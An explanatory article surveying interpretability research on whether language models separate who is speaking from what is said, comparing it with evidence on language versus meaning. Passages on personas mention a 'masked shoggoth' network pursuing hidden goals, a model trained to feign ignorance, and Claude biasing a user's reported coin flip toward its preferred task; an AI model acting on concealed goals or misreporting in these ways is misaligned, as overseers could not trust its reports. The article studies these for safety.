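# Whether language models represent who is speaking separately from what is said

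## Speakers, content and activations: the background

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. The text can come from almost anyone, including a person typing a question, an AI assistant answering it, or a character in a novel. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks compute internally, ask whether a model represents the speaker of a passage (whoever the text attributes it to) separately from its content (what it claims). A model can express the same meaning in French or English, and perhaps it can also keep a claim fixed while the speaker changes. The answer matters for character training, the part of an AI assistant's training that gives it a chosen personality and values. A developer who wants to change the assistant's manner usually wants to leave its knowledge of subjects like chemistry unchanged.

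### How a chat model processes a conversation

A person using a chatbot sees a series of turns, but the network gets one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software joins the messages and inserts special tokens, called role tags, to show where each turn starts and which role it belongs to. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that a chat model still just continues a sequence of tokens.

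*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists four roles for the chat format. The system role contains instructions and often a description of the character the developer wants. The user role contains outside input, the assistant role contains the model's own earlier output, and the tool role contains results from programs the model has called.

The tags are arbitrary. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both started from the same pretrained network, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while Zephyr-7B puts a tag naming the role before each turn. Hugging Face warns that such models perform far worse with the wrong tags. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) keeps a passage identical to the byte, changes only the role tags around it, and repeats the test across model families. Because the families use different tags, an effect that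 appears across them cannot come from the quirks of one template.

Before a model answers, the software usually adds the tag that opens an assistant turn. Without that tag, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Developers can also write the first few words of the reply and let the model continue, so text in the assistant role does not always come from the model.

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*. Google's small Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B has 64. At each layer, the network can mix in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so a role tag at the start of a message can affect every word after it. After the last layer, the network converts the latest token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.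 The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

The activation of the last word in a sentence can hold information about the topic, the grammar, the language and possibly who is talking, as well as the word itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the activation as a shared channel that the parts of the network read from and write to, but a human reader sees only a list of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a second model to translate activations into plain sentences in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Most of the research on speakers uses an older approach and looks for directions in the activations.

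A *direction* is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. To find one for sadness, a researcher might average the activations over many sad passages and subtract the average over other passages. This method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) breaks into two claims: a network combines concepts by adding their vectors, and the length of a vector gives the strength of the concept. The hypothesis has decent support for some concepts, but in at least some models it does not hold for all of them.

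If the speaker were a direction of this kind, an activation would be a sum with one term for content and another for the speaker. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, write down almost exactly that. They place one text in an assistant, a user or a system message and model its activation *h* as

$$h \approx c + \mathbf{1}[r = A]\,u + \varepsilon$$

Here *c* is the content together with whatever else the network is computing, *r* is the role, and *u* is an offset that appears only when the role is the assistant's (the bracket equals 1 in that case and 0 otherwise). The last term, *ε*, covers everything else. The equation is an optimistic hypothesis. If *u* changed completely with every new sentence, the equation could still hold, but nobody could identify the speaker without first knowing the content.

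### Why a text predictor would keep track of the author

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. It isn't given labels for who wrote what, but inferring the author would help it predict the text, because one author's statements are far more consistent than those of different authors.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows this with a toy encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both, contradictions included. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long. The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but within an article, a few statements narrow down the type of author, which helps predict what comes next. The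 network learned this relationship. From its internal state at the fifth token, a simple linear classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type statements 89% of the time.

Real authors are much messier than this, and Andreas concedes that real models infer them less cleanly. Still, GPT-3 showed something similar in ordinary prose when Andreas gave it a scene in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, and then added that Pat was wrong. Both samples were hand-picked, but the second keeps Pat's belief separate from the physics. Andreas concludes that a model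 trained on authors with incompatible beliefs need not have beliefs of its own as a whole, and that the beliefs belong to the agents it is modelling at the time.

A *persona* is a character that a model can write as, with its own traits, knowledge and manner. After pretraining, a model has many personas, and none is the default. Developers can already get a rough assistant by giving the model the start of a dialogue between a person and a helpful AI; one early prompt used fourteen sample conversations. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the network so that its replies in assistant turns come closer to what they want. This creates a default persona, *the Assistant*. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares the Assistant to a character in a novel that the model is writing. *The Persona Selection Model*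 (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training mostly selects and refines a persona that was already available after pretraining. On both accounts, the Assistant is distinct from the network, which can also write the lines of the user or a villain.

### Four senses of "who is speaking"

The sentence "The Sun goes round the Earth" can enter a chat in several ways. A user can type it, or the Assistant can state it, which would be an error. The user can ask the model to play a scholar in 1500, who can state it in good faith because Copernicus has not yet published his case for a moving Earth. Or the Assistant can quote it from an old textbook.

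| Setting | Role slot | Who is writing | Who claims it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user types it | user | the user | the user |
| The Assistant states it | assistant | the Assistant | the Assistant |
| The model plays a scholar of 1500 | assistant | the scholar | the scholar, within the play |
| The Assistant quotes a textbook | assistant | the Assistant | the textbook's author |

"Who is speaking" can refer to the **role slot**, the position in the chat format that the tags mark. Li and colleagues isolate the slot by changing the tags while holding the text fixed. The slot identifies the speaker only roughly. For example, the last three rows of the table share a slot, so a model that tracked only slots could not distinguish the Assistant from the scholar.

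"Who is speaking" can also mean the **current speaker as opposed to the other one**, a distinction like that between "I" and "you", which switch referents at every turn. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotion along different directions from the other party's. The directions were the same whether the speakers were the user and the Assistant or two characters with generic names. A network could therefore register that the speaker has changed without representing who either speaker is.

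The **persona** can also vary. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the Assistant with four characters that the model plays in the first person (a janitor in a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories that it narrates. The role slot is the same throughout, so any difference must have another source. Playing the scholar and telling a story about the scholar may also differ inside the network, even if the scholar's line about the Sun is the same in both.

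Lastly, some research studies a single **trait**, such as sarcasm or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Different personas can share a trait. For example, the scholar and the Assistant can both be sarcastic. Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and colleagues, who found components of a model's activations that respond to sarcastic or secretive people in ordinary text. Strengthening those components made the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. This changes how the Assistant behaves, but it may not change the model's representation of who is talking.

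### Content, style and assertion

*Content* here means the proposition that a sentence expresses. "The Sun goes round the Earth" and "The Earth has the Sun circling it" have the same content. *Style* is how a text words its content, and it often reveals who is speaking. In an example from Hugging Face, a chatbot instructed to talk like a pirate is asked how many helicopters a person can eat. Any assistant would answer none, because helicopters are machines, but this one's use of "ye" and "matey" identifies the speaker as a pirate.

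Differences in wording can confound these experiments. For example, a classifier that separates the pirate from the Assistant may have learned only to detect the word "ye". The cleanest designs therefore keep the wording identical and change only the tags or the preceding text.

*Assertion* is the act of putting content forward as true. The textbook quotation has the same content as the Sun sentence, but the Assistant does not assert it. In fiction, it is harder to tell what is being asserted. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character announces that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may be mistaken too, and the text would be the same in either case. Likewise, a model playing the scholar might represent the claim about the Sun as false while writing it down, or playing the role might temporarily change what the model represents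 as true. We cannot tell which from the output, and this is a large part of the reason for looking at activations.

### How researchers read and change activations

A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A researcher collects activations from, say, user messages and assistant messages, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that a probe can do well on activations that have no effect on the output.

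**Steering** adds a direction to the model's activations, or subtracts it, as the model runs. If the output changes as predicted, the direction has a causal effect. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity by how often the model preferred it. Activation along a "blissful" direction correlated with the ratings (r = 0.71), but this could have been due to the activities' topics. They then added the direction while the model processed half of the activities, and the ratings of those activities rose by 212 points on average. Adding a "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. Erasure, a related technique, deletes a direction to test whether the model needs it.

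**Activation patching** copies activations from one run of a model into another. A researcher could run the Sun sentence once as a user message and once as an assistant message, copy one word's activation at one layer from one run into the other, and check whether the model now treats the sentence as coming from the other role. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the method as a variant of causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for tracing how a cause produces its effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls it the gold standard for causal attribution, though it takes a lot of compute. Results depend on the choice of prompts and measure, and *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat a patching result as evidence about one set-up, not as a full account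 of the model's algorithm.

A **sparse autoencoder feature** is one of many directions that a second network learns when researchers train it to rebuild each activation from a small number of parts. Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples of a concept, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes, so they can find features that nobody was looking for. Researchers then name a feature after the text that activates it, or after what happens when they steer with it. Only steering or another intervention shows what a feature causes. Danilov and colleagues likewise treat their statistics on when a feature is active as correlational and their steering results as causal.

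The rebuilt activations also lose information. When researchers substituted the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4's own activations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) adds that a concept may be spread over several features or carried by a more specialised one. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks down completely into readable parts. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it has now moved much of its effort to work that can help with safety sooner.

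Even a successful intervention can be misleading about how a model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample due to Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction has two components. One correlates with the concept but has no connection to the output. The other can affect the output but is normally inactive. Patching along the combined direction passes the signal from the first component to the second, which changes the answer by a route the model never uses on its own. So a researcher who turns the Assistant into the scholar by editing one direction has shown that the edit works, but not that the model ordinarily represents the speaker along that direction. Conversely, if a network represents the speaker in two places, deleting one representation may change nothing, even though the network was using it.

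## What separation would mean, and what theory leads us to expect

Suppose a researcher edits one direction in a model's activations and the Assistant starts to write like the scholar of 1500. The edit might leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone, or it might also ruin its arithmetic. In the second case the researcher has found a way to change the speaker, but speaker and content are still tangled together. Separability therefore comes in degrees, and four tests of rising strength help to define it:

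1. *Readout*: a probe that has learned to identify the speaker on some statements can also do so on statements it has never met.
2. *Additivity*: a change of speaker shifts the activations by the same amount, whatever the statement.
3. *Erasure*: deleting the information about the speaker leaves the content intact, and deleting the content leaves the speaker intact.
4. *Swap*: replacing one speaker with another changes the parts of the output that ought to depend on the speaker, and no others.

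The ranking is rough. A sufficiently elaborate edit could pass the swap test in a model that fails additivity, for instance.

### The tests at work

The readout test requires new statements because a speaker's favourite topics can mislead a probe just as the pirate's "ye" can. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give a similar example in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, where a probe for French could also pick up maleness if French text were disproportionately about men. The obvious remedy is to have every speaker make every statement.

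That arrangement also makes it possible to check additivity. Let speakers A and B each make the same two statements, and take one reading from the model's activations each time. With invented readings, the results might be:

| | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Statement 2 | 2 | 4 |

The *interaction* is the effect of changing the speaker on statement 2, minus the effect of the same change on statement 1:

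$$(r_{B2} - r_{A2}) - (r_{B1} - r_{A1}) = r_{A1} - r_{B1} - r_{A2} + r_{B2}$$

In this example the interaction is 1 − 3 − 2 + 4 = 0. Moving from A to B adds 2 to the reading for either statement, so the effects of speaker and statement add. If the bottom row were 4 and 2 instead, the interaction would be 1 − 3 − 4 + 2 = −4, because moving from A to B would raise the reading for one statement and lower it for the other. Both speakers would average 2.5, so a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that the speaker made no difference. A probe trained on statement 1 to tell the speakers apart would rank them in the wrong order on statement 2.

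Additivity can fail less badly than this. If the rows are 1, 5 and 2, 10, the interaction is 4, but any reading above 3 still identifies B, so the readout test succeeds. B's reading is five times A's in each row, so the interaction would disappear on a logarithmic scale. Whether two contributions add therefore depends partly on the scale. Li and colleagues assume zero interaction on the scale of the activations, because their equation adds a fixed offset for the assistant role to a content term.

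*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) applies a similar idea to behaviour by measuring how training strengthens or weakens the effects of persona attributes on a model's answers. Using 171 scaling factors, fitted separately by attribute and task, predicted the effects on new questions better than using one shared factor. A simpler model, with one term for the attribute and another for the task, recovered most of this improvement in the five pairs of models where it held up. This is encouraging for additivity, but a task is broader than a proposition, and answers can look additive even if the activations behind them are not.

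A model can pass the additivity test and still fail erasure, because deleting the direction of the speaker's offset also removes any part of the content vector that lies along it. The content loses nothing if the two vectors are at right angles, a quarter of its squared length if they are 60 degrees apart, and all of it if they are parallel.

The swap test needs two measurements, as *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) points out. The study gives a model a persona with a high or low appetite for risk, then asks it to choose between two sales regions with the same expected sales and between two phone cases that differ in colour. The persona should affect the choice of region but not the choice of case. Checking only the phone case isn't enough, because a model that ignored the persona would also give the same answer every time.

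Researchers also have to decide beforehand which outputs should depend on the speaker. Replacing the Assistant with the scholar should change the answer to "Does the Sun go round the Earth?", because the scholar believes it does, but not the answer to "What is 7 × 8?" If both answers change, the swap has damaged something the two speakers should share.

### Concepts that can vary freely

Park and colleagues also work out when a clean swap is possible. They treat a concept as any factor that can change in isolation, and call two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian do not qualify, because a word cannot become French and Russian at once. By this standard, speaker and content are separable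 for many statements. For example, the user, the Assistant and the scholar can each assert or deny that the Sun goes round the Earth.

The mathematics starts from the last step of a language model. The model turns the context *x* into a vector λ(*x*), has another vector γ(*y*) for each possible next word *y*, and makes the probability of *y* proportional to exp(λ(*x*)ᵀγ(*y*)). Adding a steering vector *v* to the context therefore changes the log-odds of word *y*₁ over word *y*₀ by

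$$v^\top\left(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0)\right)$$

If this product is positive for "queen" over "king" but zero for "roi" over "king", adding *v* makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without shifting the model towards French. Park and colleagues prove more generally that adding a steering vector of this kind raises the probability of its concept without changing that of any causally separable concept. This is an algebraic version of the swap test, at least for a single next word.

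The theorem does not guarantee that the vector exists. Park and colleagues found suitable directions for various concepts in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but each new concept needs its own evidence. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial fraction of earlier work instead uses the hypothesis mainly as an assumption to justify probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors.

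A right angle between a speaker direction and a content direction is rather weak evidence that a model represents the two separately, and an intervention would be much stronger evidence. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch and shear the space of word vectors, which usually changes the angles, and leave every prediction the same by making a compensating change to the context vectors. They therefore rescale the space using the covariance of the word vectors, so that causally separable concepts should come out perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that practically all concepts come out perpendicular under this method, including those that should not. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, acknowledge a similar problem with their own use of the method and concentrate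 on the pairs that are *not* perpendicular.

This theory is also difficult to apply to speakers because Park and colleagues assume that the output reveals the value of the concept, as "roi" reveals French. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that some concepts, such as truthfulness, have no specific word pairs that correspond to them. Speakers are an intermediate case. The pirate's "ye" pairs with the Assistant's "you", but a user and the Assistant can write the sentence about the Sun in identical words. The theorem therefore fits a speaker's style better than it fits the speaker's identity.

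### Why training might mix speaker and content

Nothing in ordinary pretraining requires a network to represent speaker and content separately. An older line of research, mostly on images, studied whether networks learn to separate the underlying factors of their data on their own. It looked for *disentangled* representations, in which changing one factor changes only one component of the representation.

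Suppose we plot texts on a graph, with some property of the speaker on one axis and some property of the content on the other, and the points form a round cloud. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the cloud looks the same, but each axis now mixes speaker and content. A learner given only the points has no way to determine which axes separate the two. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a much more general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any set of independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations make every component depend on every factor and yet leave the distribution of the data unchanged.

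They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and without labels they could not reliably tell which models had separated the factors well. They conclude that separation requires suitable assumptions about both the model and the data, not that it is impossible in practice.

Names, quotation marks and role tags help somewhat, since they hint at who is speaking. A network with rotated axes also still contains information about the speaker, and a researcher with labels can train a probe to find the tilted direction. The theorem is a bigger problem for methods that work without labels, such as sparse autoencoders.

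The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, and in real data they often are not. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use the example of foot length and height. A tall person can have tiny feet, but a network that has seen few such people may store a single factor for size. If a network instead keeps a separate component for each factor and generates people by choosing the components independently, it will produce too many tall people with tiny feet and fit the data less well. Träuble and colleagues prove that a network that chooses its components independently can reach the best possible fit to correlated data only by mixing the factors. In experiments with 4,260 models, existing methods failed to disentangle correlated factors, although a small number of labels after training was enough to correct the problem.

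Speakers and content are correlated in a similar way. Physicists write about physics, pirates talk about ships, and the Assistant seldom threatens anyone. A network that stored "physicist discussing physics" as one item would predict most text nearly as well as one that stored speaker and subject separately. It would do worse only on unusual combinations, such as a physicist writing a love letter. But the proof does not transfer directly to language models, because their internal components don't have to be independent of each other. A model can represent two factors and also learn that they tend to occur together. Novels, parodies and quotations also contain many unusual combinations. A reasonable guess is that models will separate speaker from content best when the speakers discuss the same things, as a user and an assistant do, and worst when a character is closely tied to one subject.

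### Sentences whose content depends on the speaker

Complete separation is impossible for some sentences, however a network works, because the proposition they express depends on who is speaking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John and Mary both say "I am hungry". John claims that John is hungry, and Mary claims that Mary is.

Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977) gave the standard account of *indexicals*, words such as "I", "here" and "today" whose reference depends on the context. Kaplan distinguishes a sentence's content from what he calls its *character* (unrelated to characters in fiction), a fixed rule that determines the content in a given context. A context includes an agent, a time and a place (*Kaplan on Demonstratives*, lecture notes), and the rule for "I" picks out the agent.

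Swapping the speaker of "I am hungry" therefore changes its content. To make Mary's claim, John must use different words, such as "Mary is hungry". A model could at most store the rule for "I" separately from the speaker's identity and combine the two to get the proposition. This is a problem for experiments that change only a text's role tags, because if the text contains "I", "you" or "my", the new tags may change what it claims as well as who claims it. Sentences about the Sun avoid this problem, but chats contain many first-person sentences.

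### Writing as an inferred author

The theory so far applies to learners in general, but one view specific to language models is that they infer who is writing and then continue as that author. Andreas's toy encyclopedia is an early version of this view. In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus published "Simulators", an essay that describes the network as able to simulate many sources of text, none of which is the network itself. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises a related view from Shanahan and colleagues (2023) that a model in conversation plays an agent specified by the prompt, and that this role-play explains much of the model's apparent pursuit of goals.

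If this is right, the readout test should succeed, because a summary of the author is useful whatever the topic. The swap test is harder to interpret, because a new author may hold different beliefs and so make different claims, which the model should predict.

Marks and colleagues apply this view to post-training in what they call the persona selection model. They propose that pretraining gives the network a probability distribution over personas, including many possible versions of the Assistant, and that each post-training example is evidence about which version is the real one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network starts with a 90% chance that the Assistant is polite and a 10% chance that it is rude, and that a rude Assistant is nine times as likely as a polite one to give a curt reply. By Bayes' rule, training on one curt reply makes the two equally likely, and a second independent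 one raises the chance of rudeness to 90%. Post-training can also teach new skills, such as how to call a tool. After post-training, the network still has a distribution over personas, which each conversation narrows further.

Part of the evidence is that narrow fine-tuning can change the Assistant's character broadly. Marks and colleagues also point to human-like slips that developers would have little reason to train for. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person while wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

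Activations provide evidence too. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained network usually still work on it after post-training. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active both when the Assistant faced an ethical dilemma and in stories about characters who faced one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), probes detected emotional content equally well in pretrained networks and in their instruction-tuned versions.

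These findings make it hard to believe that post-training builds the Assistant from nothing, but they show less about whether the Assistant is *only* a persona. Marks and colleagues note that post-trained models do have some new features, though under 1% of the total in one study. They also warn that reused features may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are. A theory about personas is also flexible enough that it could have explained some of the behavioural results even if those results had been different.

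### Rival pictures of what lies behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they compare several possibilities. In the "operating system" picture, the network is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the personas it runs. In the "masked shoggoth" picture, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only when doing so serves those goals. The "router" picture falls between these two, with post-training creating a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run. There might also be a second persona playing the Assistant, or an implied author directing the whole story toward some end.

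An example from Marks and colleagues shows why the router matters for separability. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. The replies could be identical, but in the second case the network appears not to know because it has changed the speaker.

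They also report an experiment in which one speaker's preferences seem to affect another's turn. In a typical version, a user says that a coin flip will decide the Assistant's task, with heads for a probability problem about dice and tails for a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The user then starts to report how the coin landed, and the network has to supply the next word of the user's turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants it favoured whichever outcome led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its pretrained version usually split about evenly. A shoggoth could explain this result, but so could an operating system in which post-training has raised the probability of the Assistant's traits for every speaker. On either explanation, the network has failed to confine the Assistant's preferences to the Assistant's turns.

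In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock accepts the persona selection model as roughly true of current systems but thinks it is incomplete. A model that reasons at length can produce an answer, write "wait", produce a different one, and pick the better of the two. This takes circuits, unrelated to personas, that prevent repetition and compare answers. The persona can affect which answers come up and which one the model picks. In Bostock's example, a baby is in the way of a robot trying to make coffee. A robot with a friendly persona either never considers kicking the baby aside or considers it and rejects it.

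Bostock worries more about future models, because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks, could make a model far more capable than anyone in its pretraining data. That data contains no real superintelligence, so the model would have to extrapolate how its persona would think and what it would value. Bostock doubts that the result would match what humans would want on reflection. Marks and colleagues agree that heavier post-training could weaken one of their main reasons for trusting the persona account, though they had not noticed the account's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

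None of these writers set out to explain separability, so the predictions in this table are inferences from their views.

| Picture | Expected result of swapping the speaker |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Beliefs, goals and manner change together, while skills common to all personas survive |
| Router | What the model appears to know can change abruptly, without any persona lying |
| Masked shoggoth | Manner changes, but the network's own goals persist under every persona |
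| Bostock's account | The model considers and chooses different answers, but its machinery for comparing them stays the same |

The pictures also leave open what a persona looks like in activation space. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out two hypotheses. One is that single directions shape behaviour across most contexts, in which case adding the same direction should have a similar effect on many different statements, as additivity requires. The other is that personas are stable regions, or basins. The effect of a small push would then tend to fade as the model returned to its usual persona, but a larger push could move it into a different persona and change many traits at once. Additivity might hold well inside one basin and fail at the edge, so an experiment with weak steering could make speaker and content look more separable than they are.

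## The comparison case: how models separate language from meaning

Researchers have already tested whether models separate language from meaning, using many of the experiments needed to test whether they separate speaker from content. A multilingual model that translates "flower" into Chinese has to combine a meaning with a choice of language. It might use one representation of flowers for every language, or learn a separate translation rule for each pair of languages. The evidence mostly favours a shared representation, with some important limits.

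### Meaning in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (*Do Llamas Work in English?*, 2024) studied Llama 2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English. They gave a model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), to translate. They watched the answer form using the *logit lens*, which takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into word probabilities and applies it to earlier layers.

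The largest model has 80 layers. For the first 40, the lens showed probability spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. From layer 41 to 70, the English word "flower" was the most probable, and the Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers.

In the middle layers, much of the activation pointed in directions that have no effect on the next word, which the lens cannot detect. Wendler and colleagues proposed that these layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English. "Flower" would then appear in the lens because it is the nearest word to the concept, rather than because the model translates into English first and then into Chinese. However, the lens only reads activations, so it could not show whether the concept and the language can change independently.

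### Changing the language and the concept one at a time

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this with activation patching on Llama 2 7B, using 200 pairs of prompts. Each prompt gives five example translations and then a word for the model to translate. For example, the source prompt might be for translating "book" from German into Italian, and the target prompt for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the activation of the source prompt's last token, the quotation mark that opens the answer, into the same place in the target run, then let that run finish. They did this separately at each layer.

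| Layer at which they copied the activation | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the early layers, the last token holds nothing specific to the translation, so copying it changes nothing. By layer 12 it holds the output language but not yet the concept, so copying it changes only the language, and in later layers it holds both.

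To change the concept alone, Dumas and colleagues copied activations from a different place, the German word for "book", to where the target prompt had the French word for "lemon", at one layer and every layer after it. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered "book" in Chinese. Starting later had little effect, because by then the last token's activations already contained the concept of lemon.

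These results are still compatible with a model that has no shared concepts. It could store "book-in-German" as an indivisible unit and have a rule for turning German units into Chinese words. The copied activation would then trigger that rule and produce the same answer. To rule this out, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over several languages. Suppose an activation is the sum of a concept term *z*<sub>C</sub> and a language term *z*<sub>ℓ</sub>. The average over *k* languages is then

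$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging leaves the concept term intact and mixes only the language terms. (Li and colleagues' equation for role tags has the same form, with the assistant's offset in place of the language term.) If concept and language formed indivisible units, the average would be a mixture that fits no translation rule, and the answer should get worse.

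They averaged the model's representation of "book" over five prompts with different input and output languages and put the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt, which raised the probability of the Chinese word for "book". Averaging over five sets of examples in a single language pair did not raise it, so the gain came from mixing languages. Five other models showed the same improvement, and Llama 2 could also write good definitions of the averaged concepts.

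The separation is less clear in Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5. Copying at some layers changed only the language, but this effect was weaker, which suggests that these models determine the language and the concept at overlapping depths. The averaging experiment may also be flawed, because one of the five input languages was Chinese, the language of the desired answer.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (*When Meanings Meet*, 2026) avoided this problem by leaving English and the target prompt's languages out of the average. They tested 256 pairs of concepts at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM, a small model trained mainly on European languages. From early in training, the averaged concepts produced translations about as accurate as the model's ordinary ones, or more accurate, for most language pairs.

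Körner and colleagues also read the outputs by hand and found that part of the gain came from the model picking a different sense of a word rather than translating better. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Asked to translate it, the model might choose "avocado", but with the averaged activation it chose "attorney", which was the intended answer. Few languages use one word for both, so averaging favours the meaning the languages share. This somewhat weakens the claim that averaging improves translation, but it fits the idea of a shared concept rather well. For the rarest words, averaging made translations from French and Spanish worse.

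### From single words to propositions

All of those experiments used nouns. When the question is who said what, the relevant content is a whole proposition, and there are fewer results about propositions.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The task has three parts: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language. The researchers edited each part by replacing groups of features. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". The replacement features in both cases came from English prompts. Replacing the language features changed the language of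 the answer but not the operation or the word it applied to.

This is close to passing the swap test, though the synonym features worked only at about four times their natural strength or more. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers had labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were among the influential features in all three. The shared features for "large" also connected more strongly to the English word than to the others. Transformer Circuits Thread describes English as the default output of an otherwise multilingual representation.

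To test how general this sharing was, the same researchers compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later found that the overlap also grows with the length of the text. The last sentences of translated paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did, whereas the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs shared fewer. They tentatively suggest that the model represents the meaning more fully as it processes more text. If the same is true of speakers, experiments on single sentences may understate how well a model separates the speaker from the content.

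The most direct evidence about propositions concerns negation. "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight" share almost all their words but make opposite claims. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) took 150 such pairs in each of four languages and averaged the difference in activations between the negative and positive versions. They then added the resulting direction to a model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model translated a sentence. They counted a success only if the translation gained or lost its negation as intended, stayed in the right language and kept the rest of its content.

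Across six models, adding the direction derived from English sentences introduced a negation in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and subtracting it removed one in 77% to 99%. The rate for random directions was typically 0%. The direction also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to define it. In 44 cases the models had translated a Chinese negative with a word such as "unwilling" rather than "not", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of them. It is therefore hard to argue that the direction Nguyen and colleagues found controls only one grammatical marker. However, negation is only one part of a proposition, and nobody has moved an entire claim between languages in this way.

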